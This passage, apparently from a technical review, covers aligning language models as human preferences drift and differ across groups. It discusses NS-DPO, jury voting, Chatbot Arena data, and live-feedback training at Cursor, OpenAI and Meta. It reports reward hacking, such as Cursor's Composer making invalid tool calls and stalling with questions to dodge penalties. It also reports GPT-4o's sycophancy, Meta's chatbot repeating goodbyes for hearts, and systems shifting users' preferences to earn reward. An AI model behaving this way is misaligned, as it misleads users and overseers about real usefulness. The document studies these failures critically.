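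- The reference policy produces varied enough responses to reveal every feature's effect.
- Every step supplies at least some minimum number of comparisons, and no step supplies more than some maximum.

With $n$ comparisons and a suitable discount, the regret then satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_T = \tilde O\big(d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big), \qquad \gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, whereas standard results for fixed preferences need only four times as much. The choice of $\gamma$ balances two errors. A low $\gamma$ relies on few comparisons, so chance has more effect, while a high one relies on comparisons that no longer reflect what people want.

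The bound shrinks with more data only if the total drift $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If preferences drift at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound gets worse as feedback accumulates. The developer must also know $B_T$ in advance, which is difficult because it depends on how people's preferences will change.

For the company, the main limitation is that regret counts only rewards at time $T$. The theorem assumes the population has one reward function at each step. It gives no guarantee for a group whose preferences differ from that function, even if the group supplied most of the early data.

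### Tests with sudden and gradual change

The simplest test simulated a policy with eight weights instead of a language model, using 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually by 90 degrees over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. For this amount of drift, the formula gives a discount of about 0.94. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the new preferences correctly with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value mattered little. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent comparisons, eventually did about as well as NS-DPO when it covered the last 33 steps, but did worse when it also included comparisons from the period of change.

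The other tests trained adapters on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that Meta released in 2023. In one, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs of responses with one automatic scorer before a change point and another after it. They varied the change point and the share of pairs on which the two scorers disagreed. When that share was high and the change was recent, NS-DPO beat the methods that ignore time by up to 20 points. It stayed above 50% accuracy throughout, while ordinary DPO learned the old scorer's preferences. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when the scorers disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when preferences didn't change.

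A second test switched from a helpfulness scorer to a safety scorer. NS-DPO again did better, and its lead was larger when the change was more recent. However, its value of $\gamma$ depended on the true date of the change, which a company wouldn't know. When the same switch was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

The third test simulated a gradual change from one country's opinions to another's. It used survey questions on global issues, along with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The simulated choices followed American opinion for the first third of the 100 steps, then a steadily shifting mixture of American and German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, and only the second country's opinion for the last third. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity in the two countries differed by at least 20 points, and tested the model on new questions.

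With $\gamma = 0.95$, the second country's opinions had about 92% of the weight, compared with about half in ordinary DPO. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the second country's choices in all three versions, while the methods that ignore time predicted around 55%. Writing the time step into the prompt didn't help much.

The country test is the closest to the company's situation because one group's feedback replaces another's. But it counts only the second country's opinions as correct, so a model that no longer reflected American opinions at all would lose no points, even though it would serve American users worse.

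### Updating a jury instead of a policy

Freedman wants models to keep up with changing values so that they don't lock in old ones. She asks readers to imagine that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had succeeded in creating AI and aligned it with their own values. If people had used that system as widely as they use language models now, it would have held later generations to views they came to reject.

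Her method, adaptive pluralistic alignment, is the voting scheme mentioned earlier. A jury of personal reward models, built on a frozen basis, votes to choose among the policy's candidate responses. When values seem to have shifted, the developer asks new people some of the original questions and adds their reward models to the pool, leaving the policy unchanged.

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis had six functions, one for each moral concern in a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. She set each century's weights by hand. For example, the 16th-century cohort was 75% traditionalists, who put the most weight on authority and purity, and 25% reformists. The 21st-century cohort was 70% progressives and 30% conservatives.

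Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the candidate responses, and separate copies of it rated how far each response upheld each of the six concerns. Each simulated person judged 20 random pairs of responses. From these choices, the method inferred preferences that ordered 86% to 91% of new pairs the same way as the person's true reward, depending on the century.

The juries then voted on three questions with ten candidate responses each. Every jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times. She compared four voting rules:

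- Plurality counts first choices.
- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices.
- Borda count rewards a high average position.
- Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head majorities.

Her main choice was instant runoff, because language models often produce several similar responses, and adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the result of the vote.

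When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. A mixed jury, with ten members from each century, gave these results:

| Question | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, because heaven set man over woman | Give the vote to women who earned it through war work |
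| Should marriage law make the husband head of the household? | Yes, as a king governs his realm | Yes, he has earned the final word, but he should listen first |
| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes | Yes |

The voting rule changed the outcome on two of the three questions. The first two rules depend on first choices, so they favour responses that a large bloc likes best, while the other two can favour a compromise that few people rank first.

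Under every rule, the mixed jury's most frequent winner differed from all of the 21st-century juries' favourites. Including equal numbers from each century gave two-thirds of the votes to people from the past, even though an equal split may sound neutral. A developer who kept adding new jurors without removing old ones would have the same problem.

The simulation is better evidence that the method runs as intended than that it tracks real moral change. The 20th-century jury also voted to punish witches under all four rules, which shows how crude the invented weights are. Freedman acknowledges that when a jury comes from one uniform cohort, its choice largely follows from how she defined that cohort. She also assumed the six-part basis instead of learning it from data, so the test couldn't show how the method handles a new moral concern that the basis doesn't measure.

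### How far the jury can lag behind

Freedman proposes retiring old jurors with a sliding window. At each step, the developer recruits $N$ people at random from the current population, fits their reward models, and removes every juror recruited $\omega$ or more steps ago. She didn't test this version in the simulation, but she proves a bound on how far such a jury can differ from the population.

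A juror's ranking depends only on the relative sizes of their weights, since doubling all of them changes no vote. We can therefore represent each person by a direction, or equivalently a point on a sphere of radius 1. The population at time $t$ is a distribution $\mu_t$ over these points, and the jury is another distribution, $\hat\mu_t$. The distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one into the other. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when every point in one is exactly opposite every point in the other.

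To get from the fitted jury to the present population, one can go through two intermediate distributions. The first is $\tilde\mu_t$, which contains the same jurors with their true preferences. The second is $\bar\mu_t$, the average of the whole populations at the $\omega$ steps in the window. The direct distance can't exceed the sum of the three stages:

$$W_1(\hat\mu_t,\mu_t) \;\le\; \underbrace{W_1(\hat\mu_t,\tilde\mu_t)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{W_1(\tilde\mu_t,\bar\mu_t)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{W_1(\bar\mu_t,\mu_t)}_{\text{staleness}}$$

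Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights to a few noisy choices. Moving every fitted juror to that juror's true position is one way to turn $\hat\mu_t$ into $\tilde\mu_t$, so the estimation error is at most the average fitting error. More comparisons per juror reduce it, but a longer window doesn't. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors can't represent everyone exactly.

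The staleness term comes from old jurors. Suppose the population moves by at most $\delta$ per step. A population from $j$ steps ago is then at most $j\delta$ from the present one. The window gives equal weight to populations that are $0, 1, \dots, \omega-1$ steps old, so

$$W_1(\bar\mu_t,\mu_t) \le \frac{\delta}{\omega}\sum_{j=0}^{\omega-1} j = \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With a window of 11 steps and a drift of 0.02 per step, staleness is at most $10 \times 0.02/2 = 0.10$. It reaches this maximum when opinion always moves in the same direction, and is lower when opinion swings back and forth. The average juror in this window is five steps old. In NS-DPO with a long history and $\gamma = 0.95$, the weighted average age is 19 steps, the same as in a 39-step window.

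A longer window lowers sampling error by including more jurors, but it also makes the jury's preferences more out of date. Freedman expects sampling error to shrink slowly when the basis has many functions. With six functions, it falls at a rate close to $(\omega N)^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes about 32 times as many jurors. The next table assumes that sampling error is exactly $(\omega N)^{-1/5}$, with 30 recruits per step and a drift of 0.02. The implied constant of 1 is invented, so only the pattern in the table is meaningful, not the exact values.

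| Window | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The best window here is seven steps, but it would be about 22 if drift were only 0.005 per step. The developer therefore needs an estimate of the drift to choose a good window, just as they would to choose $\gamma$ in NS-DPO.

A jury with a small error can still make the wrong decision, because a few votes can change the winner of a close contest. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of the 200 mixed juries of 30 drawn from the same population.

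### When an early group stops sending feedback

Both methods treat older feedback as more likely to be out of date. This is reasonable if new feedback comes from the same population as the old. In the company's case, however, the American raters may have stopped sending feedback while Americans continue to use the assistant. The raters' preferences may not have changed, even though their comparisons are getting older.

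In the example from the theory, group A prefers response 1 with probability 0.8 and group B with probability 0.3. If A sends all the feedback in the first 50 steps and B sends the same amount in the next 50, ordinary DPO ends up giving response 1 a probability of 0.55 in the ideal case, assuming a base model that favours neither response and $\beta = 1$. NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives A's comparisons only 7% of the total weight and ends at 0.34.

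If A's members have come to agree with B's, 0.34 is the better answer. If they still use the product and their preferences haven't changed, NS-DPO has removed most of their influence because they stopped answering questions. The training data are identical in both cases, so no choice of $\gamma$ can distinguish them.

In the ideal case, the discount doesn't affect pairs that only group A rated, but in real training it makes A's comparisons less able to counteract side effects of training on group B's.

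A developer could discount each group separately. If $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of current users and $T_g$ is the date of its latest comparison, comparison $i$ from that group would have the weight

$$s_g\,\frac{\gamma_g^{\,T_g-t_i}}{\sum_{j\in g}\gamma_g^{\,T_g-t_j}}$$

Each group's weights then add up to its share of users, however long ago the group last sent feedback. Within each group, newer comparisons still get more weight. With two groups of equal size, the policy in the example returns to 0.55.

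This requires information that NS-DPO doesn't use. Every comparison needs a group label, and the company must know who its current users are, including those who never give feedback. It also has to estimate a discount $\gamma_g$ for each group, ideally by asking the same people the same questions again. Even then, a group that has given no feedback for five years would keep its full influence based on five-year-old answers. Only new answers from its members could show whether that is still justified.

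The sliding-window jury has the same weakness. Freedman's bound assumes that recruits are a random sample of the whole current population. If every juror in the window comes from India and half the users are American, the jury represents people who send feedback instead of people who use the assistant. If everyone within a group agrees and the two groups are a distance of 1 apart, the jury is 0.5 from the population of users, five times the staleness in the example above. Shortening the window or recruiting more people through the same channel doesn't help.

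The jury is easier to fix, though, because its membership is explicit. The company could invite users at random or reserve seats for each group, and keep the most recent American jurors until it finds replacements. Adding 30 new American jurors would take only 600 comparisons, at 20 each. But if Indian jurors hold 60% of the seats and vote together, they win every dispute with the Americans under majority rule, even if the jury represents the users accurately.

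### Whose preferences count, and from when?

Wu and Bodhwani argue that developers should say whose judgments define success, whether those of the whole population, a country or a subgroup. When preferences change, developers must also say the date of the judgments they mean. NS-DPO and the sliding-window jury both favour the most recent judgments, and that choice needs its own justification.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest that a system can satisfy different people at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. They argue that a single decision may have to disappoint someone, but later decisions can make up for it. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. No single restaurant suits them all, but a sequence of restaurants can.

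Klassen and colleagues' framework scores a sequence by measuring how well each person has done so far at chosen moments, then combining the results. One option is to multiply the scores, treating each person at each check as a separate individual. Suppose two friends disagree about 20 dinners, and each person's score is the number of dinners so far that suited them, checked after ten dinners and again after twenty. If the assistant alternates between them, the scores are 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, with a product of 2,500. If it satisfies one friend for the first ten dinners and the other for the last ten, the scores at the first check are 10 and 0, so the product is zero. Checking only at the end would rate the two plans equally. Checking after every dinner would give both plans zero, since one friend always has a score of zero after the first dinner. Klassen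 and colleagues therefore warn that a high score at every moment may be difficult or impossible to achieve.

Taking turns works when the same people share a series of decisions, such as a community setting the rules for its discussion forum. It is less suitable for the message about a loss, because each user receives a separate reply. An American who receives the religious reply does not benefit when the next person receives the secular one.

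Klassen and colleagues also warn that a system might find people easier to satisfy when their preferences are less diverse, which would give it an incentive to make those preferences more alike. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) centres on this possibility. In one of its examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant orders the food, it respects her current wishes but overrides a decision she made to protect her health. If it had gradually soothed her worries about health because that made her easier to satisfy, her later wishes would do little to justify what it did.

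The paper compares eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The present self is the one who lives through it | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | People's judgement usually improves with time | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
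| Those the person had at the start | The system should have nothing to gain from changing them | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Allows people to change naturally | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Current ones, with any influence forbidden | Rules out manipulation | May permit little except inaction |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | The system can't plan to profit from a later change | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
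| One set that the developer considers correct | Works well if the developer is right | Someone has to choose it and defend the choice |
| All of them, each with a veto | No version of the person ends up worse off than with inaction | May also permit only inaction |

Another of the paper's examples shows how the first answer goes wrong. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100 by his original preferences. It turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up his reactions over three steps therefore gains 100 points by changing him.

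Serving a user's starting preferences isn't safe either. For example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but becoming one would make him dislike it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in a life he no longer wants.

Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between two of these answers. NS-DPO treats present preferences as the correct ones, but the model stays fixed after training, so users later get a model that fits their earlier preferences. Retraining it regularly would keep it closer to current preferences, though Carroll and colleagues point out that this may not undo a preference the system helped to create. For example, once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, his feedback in each new round shows that he wants more of them.

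The same could happen with the company's assistant. If it gives only secular replies for several years, some Indian users may come to expect them and prefer them in new comparisons. NS-DPO would give those comparisons the most weight, and a sliding window would eventually remove every juror who had preferred the religious reply. To check for this, the company could survey both users and similar people who don't use the assistant. If only the users have moved towards secular replies, the assistant is a likely cause.

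That would not settle whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to influence people. They doubt that any single rule can define the best behaviour when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without such a rule. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, judge a change by whether it rests on reasons or comes from pressure. By that standard, it matters whether the Indian users had compared both kinds of reply or were no longer offered the religious one.

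## Observation of real raters and deployed products

The simulations of NS-DPO and the sliding-window jury had changing preferences built in, so they can't show whether real raters' preferences change, or how fast. Better evidence comes from a public website that showed visitors the same question for more than a year.

### Raters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two models and clicks one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. To ensure that neither model in a pair had changed, they kept only pairs in which each model's developer had either published the weights or offered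 a dated version as fixed.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The mean share was 17.1%. Among the fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Comparing each pair with itself matters because Arena kept replacing weak models with stronger ones. The main regression is

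$$\Pr(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta\,t$$

where $\alpha_p$ is a separate baseline for each pair $p$, $t$ is time in months, and $\beta$ is the monthly change that the pairs share. Suppose a pair of weak models gets "both are bad" 30% of the time and a pair of strong ones 10%. If Arena shows the strong pair more often, the overall share falls even though no rater has changed, and $\beta$ is zero. If the two shares become 32% and 12% a month later, $\beta$ is 2, however often each pair appears. In the real data, better models and harsher raters nearly cancelled out. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

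With the models fixed, the rise could still come from harder prompts, changes in how developers ran the models, or changes to the website. Chen and colleagues tested all three. After they adjusted for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts, the rise was 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 on easy English prompts and 1.41 for pairs of dated versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Within the periods between changes to the voting page, it was between 1.03 and 2.61, depending on which changes they counted. The log contains no text, so a subtle change in what visitors asked remains possible.

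The ranking of the models was much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time. This share fell during 2023, when there were few votes, and showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). This is reassuring for developers who train on comparisons, but it concerns only which model is stronger, averaged over all visitors and topics. One group could have moved towards religious replies and another towards secular ones without changing how often the stronger model won.

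### Changed minds or changed participants?

The vote log includes an identifier for each voter, which helps show whether existing voters became harsher or new voters were harsher. Chen and colleagues compared each identifier with itself over time. Among the 24,508 identifiers observed over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, based on only 1,292 identifiers.

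A change of participants could explain these results, because the identifiers come from network addresses, not individual people. A household or a university can share an address, and the people using it can change. The identifiers in the first test are also only 6% of the total. But for new participants to explain the rise, the people who took over an address would have to be harsher than those they replaced, and at about the same rate as on the site as a whole. It is more likely that many voters became harsher.

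Voters who arrived later were also harsher. On the same pair, a voter's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the voter arrived. Later arrivals may have been a different kind of person, or they may have already used better models elsewhere, and the data don't show which. The data also don't show whether a voter has become less tolerant of errors or better at spotting them.

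Visitors' standards seem to form slowly, since seeing a strong model in one vote did not make a visitor harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues suspect that people judge each reply against all their past experience with AI models. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so any other influence that changed steadily over the same period would fit the data equally well.

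The log doesn't record voters' countries or professions, so the closest proxy for a user group is the language of the prompt. The rise was about 1.5 points a month for English and Japanese, 2.4 for Chinese and 3.8 for Korean. Some of this spread is noise, since the standard error for Korean is 0.67, and speakers of different languages may have judged different pairs in different months. But a company shouldn't assume that all its groups drift at the same rate.

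### Why thumbs-up data may drift when comparisons don't

Chen and colleagues model each voter as having a threshold $r$, the minimum quality of an acceptable reply. A voter who sees replies of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ votes "both are bad" if both qualities are below $r$, and otherwise votes for the better reply.

A thumbs-up is also a judgment against a threshold. Arena has no thumbs-up button, so the study doesn't show directly that thumbs drift, but a simple model suggests why they would:

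$$\Pr(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma(q - r)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison depends only on the difference in quality between the two replies, so the threshold $r$ does not affect it. If $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the chance that a reply of quality 1 gets a thumbs-up falls from 73% to 50%, but its chance of beating a reply of quality 0 stays at 73%.

Such drift could mislead training. Suppose the company's assistant gives short replies in its first year and long ones in its second, and users think they are equally good. Suppose also that the threshold for a thumbs-up rises between the two years, so the short replies get 73% approval and the long ones 50%. A reward model trained on both years' ratings would learn that people prefer short replies. Giving older feedback less weight would reduce this error but wouldn't make the two years' ratings comparable.

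Drift can also look like forgetting. Suppose 60% of American users' reactions were positive before the company trained on the doctors' comparisons, and 52% are positive a year later. To find out whether the update did harm, the company could keep the old model running for a small random share of American users. If the old model's rate has fallen to 50%, the new model is no worse, and the decline comes from a change in the users.

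Chen and colleagues tested a correction of this kind. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company with several user groups would need such reference votes from each group. The researchers add that developers shouldn't remove all drift, because if users' needs have truly grown, their dissatisfaction is worth knowing about.

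### Cursor: a new model every few hours

Some products already train on their users' reactions. The code editor Cursor has two models of its own. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and Composer carries out longer requests.

The Tab cycle is the faster of the two. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified form of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. A suggestion with a chance $p$ of acceptance has an expected reward of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28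 \approx 1.01$), so the gain came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Composer's update cycle, which takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if they show no significant decline.

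In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, the code that Composer wrote stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

The model also learned to increase its reward without becoming more useful. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the rate of edits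 was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to hide in a live product, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for a problem that affects most users, but one that affects a small group would hardly change the overall figures, and the company doesn't report results by group.

The short cycle creates two further risks for groups. First, small losses can add up over the roughly 34 updates a week that a continuous five-hour cycle produces. If each update lowered a group's accuracy by 0.2 points, too little for most tests to detect, the total loss would be nearly 7 points in a week. Comparing each new version with a fixed old one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this. Second, five hours of feedback come mainly from the parts of the world where people are at work. One update might be trained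 mostly on feedback from programmers in India and the next on feedback from programmers in Europe, so the model would be trained on different groups in sequence several times a day. It is unknown whether this happens at Cursor. The team is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would make such differences between groups easier to accommodate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

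On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of the causes.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the models behave. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

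For example, suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply wins on the primary signal alone. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the primary scores haven't changed.

Most of OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B test's measures, so the test wasn't an independent check. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would probably do well on it.

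Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. Volunteers might spot problems sooner, but they may differ from ordinary users. As with Cursor, this is the company's own account. It gives no results by user group, so it doesn't show whether the people who clicked thumbs-up were the ones the flattery harmed.

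Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a similar trade-off directly at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with "Love", a heart given to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward and tested each live on about a million prompts.

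| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply after reply. Its tone also became more cheerful. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a user who came for information would probably have gained little. The gain at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

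### Earlier updates at Anthropic and Meta

Laboratories updated models on new comparisons of replies before they used reactions from the public. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with hired raters. For about five weeks, the team updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week, and the raters then compared replies from the latest versions.

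Anthropic avoided the hardest part of the problem by training its final models on the comparisons from before the weekly updates as well as those collected during them. Raters preferred these models, but the pool of raters had also changed, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, so they ran a controlled experiment with datasets of equal size. They also suggested that raters' expectations might have shifted after weeks of seeing better models, which anticipates the Arena result.

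The weekly phase also changed the mix of data. All 22,000 of its comparisons concerned helpfulness rather than harmlessness, which raised helpfulness from 69% to 73% of the total. This modest shift would have continued if the team had kept collecting data in the same way.

Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the company started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them throughout. Touvron and colleagues (2023) nevertheless report in *Llama 2* that the model lost some abilities, rather than the preferences of particular user groups, between rounds. They responded by reusing samples from earlier rounds, a form of replay.

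### A small model that learned on the job

At Anthropic and Meta, people supervised each round. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied updates without human supervision, using only simulated users. A model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked on 30 tasks a day. Each night, the system trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, together with recent examples from earlier nights.

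The main task was online shopping, scored from 0 to 100 on purchases the model had never practised. The model started at about 13, and how its score changed depended on the judge.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score, or range across runs |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 by day 7; 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model's own judgment | 55 on day 7; 27 on day 14 |
| Its own judgment, with the user's words | 52 around day 6; 15 on day 14; 5 after a year |
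| A separate model that read the user's reaction (four of five runs) | 53–60 on day 14; 36–44 on day 30; 9–22 on day 60 |

The judge in the last row was the third version. The second version had counted polite thanks as success. When one simulated customer wrote "thank you so much for trying" and left without buying anything, the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had gone well. Three of the five runs with that judge collapsed after one night of such lessons. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. One of its five runs still collapsed after the first night. The other four got worse slowly, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. Kongsilp doesn't know why, though these runs produced only about two usable lessons a day.

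In a second test, the model handled customer service for people who couldn't see whether it had changed their booking correctly, and they often thanked it when it had failed. Failed conversations supplied 80% of what it learned from their reactions. Within 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. The company's groups could also include people who can't recognize a failure. For example, a patient may sincerely thank the assistant for a wrong dose that a doctor could often spot.

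About three-quarters of the lessons based on true outcomes came from airline tasks, where the model already succeeded more often. For the larger model, airline success rose from 28% to 35%, but success on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small, with three runs per condition, and had no comparison run without learning. If the same pattern holds for user groups, a model that learns only from its successes would learn most from the groups it already serves well.

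### Who gives the feedback

The people who respond determine what the model learns in each of these products and experiments, and they are rarely a fair sample of its users. On Arena, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged pairs, about 28 times as many per identifier as the rest. With them removed, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.65 points a month, almost the same rate as before, so heavy voters didn't cause the drift. But if the votes had been used as training data, each heavy voter would have had that many times the influence of an ordinary voter. When the team at Anthropic reviewed its raters, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

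Many users say nothing about the replies they get. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages from a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages asked for another attempt and included some feedback, but only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Some users gave little feedback, while others showed clear and consistent preferences.

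The form of the feedback also affects which preferences it reveals. In a sample of 5,000 of these users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual or humorous one. Meta's Love reactions pushed its chatbot in the opposite direction. The two services probably attract different people and requests, but part of the contrast may arise because users rarely give Love reactions to good answers on serious topics such as tax.

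A group that gives feedback more often can gain influence over the model without anyone intending it. Suppose American and Indian users receive the same number of replies, but the Americans react to 2% of them and the Indians to 0.5%. The Americans then supply 80% of the feedback. Counting each Indian reaction four times balances the groups but also magnifies the noise in the smaller sample. Within each group, the people who react may still differ from those who don't. Giving each person equal weight, as LoRe does, keeps the most active users from dominating but can't represent people who never respond.

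A limit on clicks per person wouldn't stop coordinated raters, because each of them may respond only once. At Meta's rate of one Love reaction per thousand messages, 100,000 replies on some topic would receive about 100 Love reactions, and a hundred people acting together could double that with one click each. They would have much less influence if the company chose its raters at random. If it invited 1,000 users from a million, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of the hundred were included.

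None of these companies reports how much of its feedback is coordinated. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but give no figure. They tried filtering out reactions that rewarded unsafe replies, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead. Model rankings can be fragile. Chen and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first.

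Filtering can also disadvantage minorities. Jin and colleagues call it essential for noisy conversation data, and one of their filters discards a rewritten reply if a reward model scores it below the original. If that reward model was trained mostly on feedback from Americans, the filter could discard the religious replies that Indian users asked for. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would have the same effect more directly. Bai and colleagues didn't filter by agreement, and chose raters mainly for the quality and variety of their writing. But they also tried raters from other countries, judged from spot checks that those raters' data was considerably worse, and worked with people in the United States on that platform. A safer filter would test raters on questions with a known right answer, such as whether a reply contains an arithmetic error, and not on matters of taste.
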